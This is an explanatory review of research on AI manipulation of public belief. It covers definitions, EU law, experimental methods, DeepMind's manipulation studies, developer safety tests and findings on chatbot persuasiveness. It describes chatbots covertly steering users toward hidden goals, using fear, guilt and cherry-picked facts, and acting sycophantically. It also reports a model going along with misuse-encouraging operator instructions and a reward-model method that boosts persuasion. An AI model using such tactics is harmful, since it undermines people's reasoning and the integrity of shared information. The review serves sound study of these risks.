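# How AI systems can manipulate public belief and degrade information integrity: the research questions and the evidence

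## What counts as AI manipulation of public belief?

AI manipulation of public belief occurs when artificial intelligence systems change what people think by bypassing their judgement rather than informing it. Most research on it concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these systems about news, health and politics, and campaigners use them to write messages. These uses can change beliefs, often in harmless or welcome ways, so researchers need to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence. They have proposed several ways to do this, which classify some cases differently.

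Suppose a city is about to vote on a congestion charge, a daily fee for driving into the centre, and an undecided resident asks a chatbot about it.

The Yes campaign might run the chatbot openly, with the campaign's name in a banner on the screen. The chatbot would cite real figures on traffic and pollution, make the best case it can for the charge, and answer her objections.

The guide might be disguised. The same campaign runs it and has instructed it to persuade people to vote Yes, but the banner reads "neutral voter information". Nothing it tells her about the charge is false. But it learns that her son has asthma, and it brings up the asthma every time she asks about cost.

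The AI system might present fabricated evidence. In this case, the campaign has written the system's instructions to include a made-up study in which child asthma admissions in a neighbouring city halved after a similar charge was introduced.

Or it might be an ordinary assistant with no stake in the vote. It tells her the charge will be £5 a day, not the £12 the council settled on, because the lower figure appeared in an early draft of the plan.

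The campaigner, the disguised guide and the fabricator all practise *persuasion*, which is any influence, honest or not, aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. The disguised guide also practises *manipulation*, which is persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's capacity to reason. The resident can hardly discount a bias she doesn't know about, or reason clearly about cost while the guide keeps frightening her about her child. The fabricator adds *deception*, deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Its invented study is *disinformation*, false or misleading content spread in order to deceive. The £5 figure is *misinformation*, which is false or misleading content regardless of intent.

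*Information integrity* is the condition in which people can find accurate, traceable and varied information and can tell it from falsehood. The ordinary assistant damages it even when no one is trying to manipulate the public, and may well do more damage than the fabricator if more people use it.

### Manipulation as a harm in itself

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) defined manipulation specifically for systems that generate text. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, which has since adopted their account for its own testing.

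Their widest category is influence, which includes coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through threats or incentives that nobody could reasonably resist, while exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist. It takes two forms, manipulation and rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

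Under their definition, an AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. First, it reaches users in a way that is likely to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Second, it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. Third, it is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that instils false beliefs. Because the definition includes "reinforce", a chatbot can manipulate someone without changing her mind, by strengthening what she already believes. Because it includes "likely", the test is probable effect, and applying it doesn't require showing that the AI intended anything.

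Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and also shames a client about their body.

More distinctively, the account separates two kinds of harm. *Outcome harm* is any harm that results from persuasion, including honest persuasion. For example, someone may persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. *Process harm* is the damage that the persuasion itself does to a person's autonomy or grasp of the evidence, and only manipulation causes it.

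El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process of manipulation because its outcomes depend heavily on circumstance. For example, advice to count calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. Gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own sense of reality, is objectionable whoever the target is. They also expect people to make worse choices when their judgement is impaired, so curbing the process should prevent many of the bad outcomes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which bases experiments on this account, adds the practical reason that a model's behaviour is what testers can reliably observe before its release. Its results only weakly support the idea that process predicts outcome, since the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people's beliefs or behaviour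 changed.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation undermines autonomy. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that experiments are needed to establish whether manipulative technology deprives people of autonomy. In a paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Sarah Buss argues that manipulators usually let their targets choose, and rely on them to do so. *The Ethics of Manipulation* replies that false beliefs stop people from reaching the ends they have freely chosen, which is also a kind of loss of autonomy.

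That reply works well if the resident votes Yes because of a study that doesn't exist, but less well if she laughs at the study and votes No. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, because it attempts to subvert the target's deliberation. But a failed attempt leaves her reasoning intact, and "harm" seems a strong word for that. Counting attempts makes more sense as a measure of how a model behaves than as a measure of harm.

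### Hidden influence, or leading people astray

Two older philosophical ideas lie behind the DeepMind account. One is that manipulation is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on people's decisions that targets and exploits their vulnerabilities. The paper followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a data firm accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their weak points. Manipulation differs from rational persuasion and coercion because people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. People who are manipulated find out afterwards, if at all, and then feel played.

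The other idea comes from *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996), which describes a person as having three psychological levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and attention should go to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation. In this account, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. This explains why deception is only one kind of manipulation. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello both by giving him a false belief about Desdemona and by working him into a jealous rage.

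El-Sayed and colleagues took the exploitation of vulnerabilities from the hidden-influence view but left covertness out of their definition, and there is a good case for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. The chatbot might tell the resident that everyone on her street will think less of her if she votes No, and she would see exactly what it was doing. El-Sayed and colleagues list this tactic, which they call social conformity pressure, among their manipulative strategies. Susser and colleagues would call it a failed attempt, because once she notices the pressure she can allow for it when she decides.

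This disagreement affects how much labels can help. Telling people who runs a chatbot and what it is for would remove most of the manipulation if manipulation means hidden influence, but it may not reduce the pressure on people at all if manipulation means impaired reasoning.

Some AI researchers still treat covertness as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. Suppose the disguised guide from the earlier example didn't involve asthma and offered only accurate, relevant evidence, but kept its disguise. It would clearly be manipulation under this definition. Under the 2024 DeepMind wording, the answer depends on whether the disguise itself counts as misrepresenting information. Akbulut and colleagues have since described rational persuasion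 as relying on transparent goals, which would exclude the guide. That requirement seems right, because people judge evidence partly by who selected it.

### The European Union's legal test

European law sets a much higher bar. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited some AI practices outright since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The original proposal on manipulation covered only "subliminal" techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the later addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques to amendments from the European Parliament.

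The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, break the ban into four conditions that must all hold at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
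4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

The fabricator appears to meet the first three conditions of the legal test. The campaign is using an AI system, the invented study is a deceptive technique, and the resident votes Yes because of it when she would have voted No. But the result is one vote on a £12 charge, and it is hard to see what significant harm a regulator could point to, so this probably isn't a prohibited practice. It is clearly manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, and it has already done process harm. If the same chatbot had used an invented study to talk a heart patient out of taking medication, it would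 have met both definitions.

The gap is wider when only belief changes. If the resident comes away believing in the study but makes no decision because of it, the third condition fails and the question of harm never arises. Much of the fear about AI and public opinion concerns slightly wrong beliefs spread across very many people, without any single damaging decision. Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower threshold for their experiments partly because ethics forbids inflicting serious harm on participants, and partly because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society. Article 5 refers to harm to a "group of persons", so a lawyer could try to argue that many small distortions amount to one significant harm to an electorate.

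### True statements and agreeable chatbots

Lies are the easy cases. Most persuasion that people actually meet is true but partial, and here the definitions need some care.

An openly one-sided argument is not manipulation on any of these accounts if its reasons are sound. Barristers and campaigners make such arguments, and their listeners know to look elsewhere for the other side. The DeepMind experiments reflect this by giving partial information to participants in every condition, including the control group, who read static cards that favoured one option. Akbulut and colleagues also call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy", because a participant's change of mind might be partly due to honest argument.

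Selective truths can mislead, however. Noggle's example is a charity that collects for a good cause and doesn't mention how much of the money goes on salaries and overheads. Similarly, suppose the chatbot tells the resident that asthma admissions fell by a third in a city that introduced a charge, but leaves out that they fell by a third everywhere else too. Noggle counts the intentional omission of relevant information as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion, and the Commission's reading of "deceptive techniques" covers misleading as well as false information. The accounts mostly agree, then, but fact-checking would miss this kind of manipulation because each of the chatbot's sentences is true.

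*Sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the truth, is harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues trace it partly to training on human ratings, which can teach a model to adapt to what users like. They describe an assistant that learns that its user doubts human-caused climate change, then shows the user less material that contradicts that doubt. No hidden sponsor gains from this and nobody is trying to change the user's mind, so it is hard to call it manipulation on the hidden-objective definition. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition could cover it because it includes the word "reinforce", but only if the other conditions also hold. Praising a user's taste in music misrepresents nothing important, but telling the user that the evidence on climate change is evenly balanced misrepresents a great deal while building the user's trust. El-Sayed and colleagues rank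 sycophancy and cherry-picking in the middle band for risk of process harm, below outright deception and gaslighting, though they concede that the ranking is inexact.

### Does manipulation require intent?

Sycophancy can arise without anyone wanting it, and this raises the most stubborn dispute in the literature.

Noggle (1996) argues that manipulation requires intent. He compares it to lying. People who sincerely say that the earth is flat are wrong but not lying, and people who sincerely try to pass on a bad belief are not manipulating. He accepts the uncomfortable implication that a committed racist who stirs up racial fear, and thinks the fear justified, is not manipulating anyone, though the racist is guilty of something else, possibly something worse. His main argument, which concerns responsibility, is that a rule against manipulating people is of little use unless they can tell when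 they are breaking it, and they can be sure of their own intentions. Susser and colleagues also include intention in their definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation collects objections to theories that require elaborate intentions. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to bring it about. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are a way of making them feel guilty, but Joan isn't conscious of doing this. Small children also manipulate their parents without elaborate intentions.

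Machines sharpen the problem. The encyclopedia entry imagines an algorithm that tries out many versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets the most votes for a candidate. It could easily settle on something that people would call manipulative had a person chosen it. One can respond in several ways:

- deny that manipulation needs any state of mind;
- insist that it does, and conclude that the algorithm merely influences people;
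- say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense;
- follow Michael Klenk, who defines manipulation by indifference to whether one's methods give people real reasons;
- put the fault with designers who took too little care.

The DeepMind papers define manipulation somewhat differently. El-Sayed and colleagues define it in terms of likelihood, while Akbulut and colleagues, who say they are building on that definition, describe it as *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The difference hardly matters in their experiments, because the researchers gave the model a covert goal in its instructions. In everyday use, where a chatbot may have picked up a bad habit in training, the difference could determine whether a conversation counts as manipulation.

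The AI Act contains a similar tension. Its ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the Commission's guidelines also apply it to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for example because the training data contained many instances of manipulation. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulative behaviour, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. This is in effect a standard of care, close to the option of blaming careless designers.

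Intent is a poor starting point for studying what AI does to public belief, although it matters for blame and the distinction between misinformation and disinformation depends on it. An observer can rarely establish what a person intended, as Noggle admits, and it is unclear what establishing a language model's intent would involve. The effect on the resident is also the same whether a campaign planned it or a training process produced it by accident.

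### One person, an audience and the supply of information

All of these definitions describe the manipulation of an individual. Public belief also depends on how many people are manipulated and on the information they have to reason with.

Judging whether an AI manipulated one person involves asking whether a conversation or message changed her mind, and by what means. Judging its effect on a whole audience also requires knowing how many people it swayed and in which direction. A message that sways one reader in a hundred changes one mind if a hundred people see it and ten thousand if a million do. Two rival campaigns of equal strength may roughly cancel out, but nothing offsets a popular assistant that leans the same way in every conversation, even if each nudge is too small for any single user to notice.

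Everyone draws on the supply of information, including people who never use a chatbot. Suppose the invented asthma study gets onto a website, a local newspaper repeats it, and other chatbots find it there and cite the newspaper. A second resident looks it up, compares two sources that appear independent, and votes Yes. Nothing has bypassed her reasoning, which was sound but relied on bad material. Philosophers make a related distinction between manipulating people's psychology and manipulating their situation. The political scientist William Riker called the second "structuring the world so you can win".

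These levels tend to appear in separate literatures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places influence and manipulation under malicious use, unreliable systems under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. The fabricator and the assistant with the £5 figure therefore belong to different chapters, even though one voter could encounter both.

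Persuasion and damage to the information supply also require different evidence. A randomised experiment can measure a chatbot's effect on individuals by comparing people who talk to it with people who do not. Estimating the effect on a whole audience also requires knowing how many people have such conversations and which views the chatbots favour. Damage to the information supply will hardly show up in such an experiment, because the control group reads the same websites as everyone else.

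## How do researchers test whether an AI system manipulates people?

Much of the evidence on AI and belief comes from randomised online survey experiments, which measure persuasion. To tell whether the persuasion was also manipulation, researchers have to separately examine how the chatbot persuaded people.

### The survey experiment, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether the disguised voter guide changes minds about the congestion charge. They would:

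1. ask 1,000 residents how strongly they support the charge, from 0 to 100;
2. assign them at random, half to a conversation with the guide and half to a chat about cooking;
3. ask everyone the same question again;
4. compare the two groups' final answers.

The cooking group is the control. Without it, the researchers would know only that people's answers changed, which could happen for other reasons, such as a news story that afternoon or people thinking harder the second time. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so these influences should affect both equally. This protection weakens if people drop out unevenly. If the guide annoys opponents of the charge so much that they close the window, those who remain will look more persuaded than they are.

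The choice of control group also determines what the comparison measures. Comparing people who talk to the guide with people who chat about cooking measures the guide's whole effect. If the control group instead read a leaflet making the same case, the comparison would measure only what conversation adds to reading. To measure the effect of hiding the campaign's role, the researchers would need a third group who talk to the same chatbot with the campaign's name on the banner.

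Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. An experiment like this produces many possible results, such as support for the charge, intention to vote, and separate results for parents and drivers. Even if the guide has no effect, about one comparison in twenty will pass the usual test of statistical significance. A dated plan makes it hard for researchers to present that comparison as the one they set out to test.

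Researchers follow up, perhaps a month later, to check whether the change lasts. An effect that fades within a day matters little if the vote is weeks away.

A harder problem is that participants may guess what result the researchers want and answer accordingly. Comparison with the cooking group doesn't solve this, because that group hears no argument it could pretend to find persuasive. The problem is most serious for small shifts on a 0–100 scale that people report minutes after the conversation, with nothing at stake. It is less serious when researchers compare two chatbots that argue for the same side, since both groups can guess equally well. Researchers can also disguise the purpose of the study, repeat the question later in an apparently unrelated survey, or ask people to stake money on their answers. These methods don't fully resolve the problem, but politeness is more likely to explain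 a shift of two points than one of twenty.

### From two averages to an effect

If the final averages are 58 for those who talked to the guide and 50 for the control group, the persuasive effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points. If answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD, which researchers can compare with results from a study that used a different scale, such as a seven-point scale.

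With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 11 points. With 50 in each, it would run from about −2 to 18, so the guide might have had no effect. The 8-point average could also mean either that everyone shifted by 8 points or that one person in five shifted by 40 and the rest didn't shift at all.

So far everyone assigned to the guide has talked to it. Outside the laboratory many people won't. Suppose the researchers instead email 500 residents a link to the guide, only half of them open it, and the final averages are again 58 and 50. The 8 points are now the *intent-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being sent the link. If the link did nothing for people who ignored it, the half who opened it must account for the whole difference:

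8 = (0.5 × effect on those who opened it) + (0.5 × 0)

The effect on those who opened it, called the *complier average causal effect*, is therefore 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 points, or 0.64 SD. If 10% of the control group had found the guide on their own, the researchers would divide by the difference between the groups, 0.5 − 0.1, and get 20 points.

The conversion assumes that the email itself persuaded nobody. A subject line about children's lungs might well sway people who never click, in which case 16 is too high. The 16 also applies only to people who open such links. The 8 is the relevant figure for a campaign deciding whether to send the email, and the 16 for someone asking how persuasive the guide is in conversation. Comparing one study's 8 with another's 16 would make equally persuasive chatbots look very different.

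### Nine experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues used a version of this design to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

The control group, about a third of the participants, read one-sided cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages with a chatbot. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, the researchers gave the chatbot a covert goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the "explicit steering" condition, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

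In the policy studies, the chatbot argued for or against measures such as police use of live facial recognition. Participants could then sign a petition, or give some of their bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small real bonus on their plan. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

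The researchers counted a belief as flipped if a participant started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards and crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if a participant started neutral or on the same side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from their published counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

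| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Belief strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
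| Staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| **Health** | | | |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Belief strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which can make effects seem larger than they are. The largest, 4.76, is for strengthened beliefs in finance under explicit steering. It corresponds to 49% compared with 17%, so the outcome was about three times as likely.

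Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The table gives some reason for caution about that ranking, since under explicit steering the chatbot strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). It looks weak in health because the cards did so well there, perhaps as a result of being presented as reviews from a focus group. The researchers acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference. They also found that participants rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others.

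The money outcomes give mixed evidence on whether participants were just trying to please the researchers. Donations rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. In finance, more people staked their bonus, but they staked it on whatever plan they had chosen, so this may reflect confidence in the plan as much as agreement with the chatbot. In health, the non-explicit chatbot strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did, which is hard to explain as an effort to please the researchers. Participants gave all these answers right after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted.

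The country results are harder to interpret. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only five of the 12 comparisons the paper tabulates (its text gives a slightly different count). American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate. Indian participants were more willing to act in the policy and health studies, for example by signing petitions or giving up money, but they strengthened their beliefs less often. These comparisons pool everyone in each country, including those who only read cards, and most of the policy topics differed from country to country. The results therefore show that people in India responded differently to the tasks, but not whether the AI manipulated them more or less.

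### Why counting tactics is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the chatbot used manipulative tactics (its *propensity* to manipulate), separately from its *efficacy* in changing beliefs and behaviour. They had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering" (attributing bad qualities to an out-group). At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's messages under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

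Tripling the tactics made little difference. Beliefs flipped in 49% of cases instead of 46%, a gap that chance could easily produce, and no other policy outcome differed significantly. This is the best evidence that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy, because the researchers assigned the two kinds of steering at random.

Akbulut and colleagues' analysis of individual tactics is weaker. People changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that contained othering or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But a chatbot may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting, so the appeals may not have caused the lower rate. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested in this analysis.

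The count of tactics is uncertain. The model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95% of clear cases, but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. In a small check on hard cases, experts agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance would predict, and with lay raters no more often than chance. Errors like these make any real link between tactics and outcomes harder to detect.

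Explicit steering did work better on some measures in finance and health. In finance, it strengthened beliefs in 49% of cases, compared with 42% without it. In health, it flipped beliefs in 55% of cases, compared with 41%. The researchers didn't count tactics in those studies, so something else may explain the difference. Participants in the health study, for example, rated the explicitly steered chatbot as more knowledgeable. The safest conclusion is that developers can't infer a model's effect on people by counting its manipulative tactics. These results don't show that such tactics are ineffective.

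The experiments also lacked a chatbot that argued openly for the same side, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from hiding the goal. Participants may not have noticed that the policy chatbot was pushing one side throughout. When asked whether it had given them a balanced and objective perspective, they rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering.

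### What other methods can show

Survey experiments are slow and expensive, so developers also use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tests that they can run on every new model. DarkBench, for example, tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tricks to keep users talking. Because benchmarks involve no people, they can show that one version of a model is more flattering than the last, but not that anyone was deceived.

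*Simulated users* allow longer conversations, with one model playing the person another is trying to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulations, giving the simulated participants different levels of expertise and resistance. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of messages under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. The simulation ranked the two conditions correctly, but both rates were more than double those with real people. When a simulated user changes its answer, researchers learn about the model playing the part and not necessarily about voters.

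In *field experiments*, researchers randomise what people encounter in everyday life, so the results reflect distraction, competing messages and the many people who never open the link. These experiments are harder to run and raise harder questions about consent. In *audits*, researchers ask chatbots the public's questions and check the answers for errors and slant. Audits are well suited to catching the ordinary assistant that gives the charge as £5, which a persuasion experiment might never test. They can't show whether users believe the answer.

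Researchers can study real posts and real audiences by observing online platforms, but it is difficult to attribute any change to AI. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that researchers first need to recognise AI-generated material, and that watermarks are easy to fake or remove. Researchers also need a baseline from before generative AI. Such a baseline hardly exists for influence operations, because most earlier work consists of separate case studies that nobody has made comparable.

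Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports, published between 2019 and 2024, on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory experiments on limited topics. Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of one message however many other causes are at work, so Lai and colleagues are a little unfair when they object that such experiments treat a single piece of content as the main cause of a belief. Their stronger point is that a laboratory doesn't reproduce repeated exposure or the other sources people consult, and observational data could help fill that gap.

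### What developers test before release

Google and xAI both publish manipulation tests, and the tests have little in common.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in September 2025. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The threshold has no numerical cutoff, so deciding whether a model has crossed it depends heavily on the company's judgement.

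Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. It ran a survey experiment with 610 people in the UK, 421 of whom talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but the company found no significant difference in the two models' effect on people and judged the new model well short of the threshold. A study of that size could easily miss a modest improvement from one model to the next, so it is better at ruling out a sudden large gain than a series of small ones. Outside testers also tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses.

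The company has since released the materials for its larger nine-study version so that others can repeat it. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls this a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world". That description is too strong because, as King also warns, behaviour in a controlled laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King says the company next plans to study audio, video and images, and models that can take actions for the user.

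Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with some exceptions for low-risk releases. Later versions of the model need another assessment only if they are materially more capable. The framework also introduces a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less severe risks, though not yet for manipulation. Testing has continued with newer models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes external testing.

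xAI's test involves no human participants. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results on MakeMeSay, a game devised by OpenAI in which one model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a codeword. The attacker may not use the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small xAI model, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that a model which does badly on such a simple benchmark poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. That is weak reassurance, since a model could be hopeless at word games and still win over a voter with a well-chosen statistic.

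The same document also reports that when the operator's instructions encouraged various kinds of misuse, Grok 4.20 went along in 32% of audit scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model having become better at following such instructions. This result may matter more, because the disguised voter guide relies on the model's willingness to go along and wouldn't need unusual powers of persuasion to be effective.

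## How persuasive are chatbots in experiments, and why?

In the largest experiments, talking with a persuasive chatbot for about ten minutes shifts people's political opinions by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. This is a larger shift than a written message produces, and larger than champion debaters produce when they argue by text. Over half of the shift is gone after a month, and most of it within a year. The leading explanation is that chatbots produce many factual claims very quickly. This probably accounts for a good part of their effect, but some results don't fit it. Many of the claims are also false.

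### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led three of the main studies. The first, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it with a chatbot that argued for a set position. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

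The researchers varied several features of the chatbot to see which ones mattered.

| Change | Gain in points | Starting from |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer release of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 | 8.6 |
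| Choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the chatbot personal data about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Bigger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same *post-training*, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from general text. Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although outside estimates suggest both are much larger. It was also more persuasive than the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which was probably the same size. OpenAI had evidently changed something in post-training that made the model more persuasive, but the researchers couldn't see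 what.

They also tried to train models for persuasion themselves. They first fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this produced no significant gain. Their second method used a *reward model*, a separate model that scores possible replies. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score.

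The second method raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so people can build a persuasive chatbot without a commercial model or the safeguards that come with it. The method added much less to commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

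Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other strategy the researchers tried, including storytelling and appeals to what other people think. Two strategies did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One was moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Both come from research on human persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they may work better for people than for chatbots, which users may find less empathic.

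Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined every method that increased persuasion. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of features, then measured their actual effect. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

The advantage of conversation over a written message is less clear than these figures suggest. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their experiments may have been too small to detect a gain of three points. But a nine-minute conversation contains far more argument than a 200-word message, so some of the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured may come from the extra material rather than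 the interaction.

### Chatbots against people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human, and weren't told which. The researchers instructed all the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to use facts and evidence.

The researchers sought out good human persuaders and gave them incentives to try hard. They started with ordinary online workers, then held a four-round persuasion tournament for 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policy proposals, and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also paid £140 an hour to hire canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000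 such conversations in their careers. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even the most persuasive human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's. This comparison excludes the canvassers, whom the researchers analysed separately. The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who began on the other side, 48% ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

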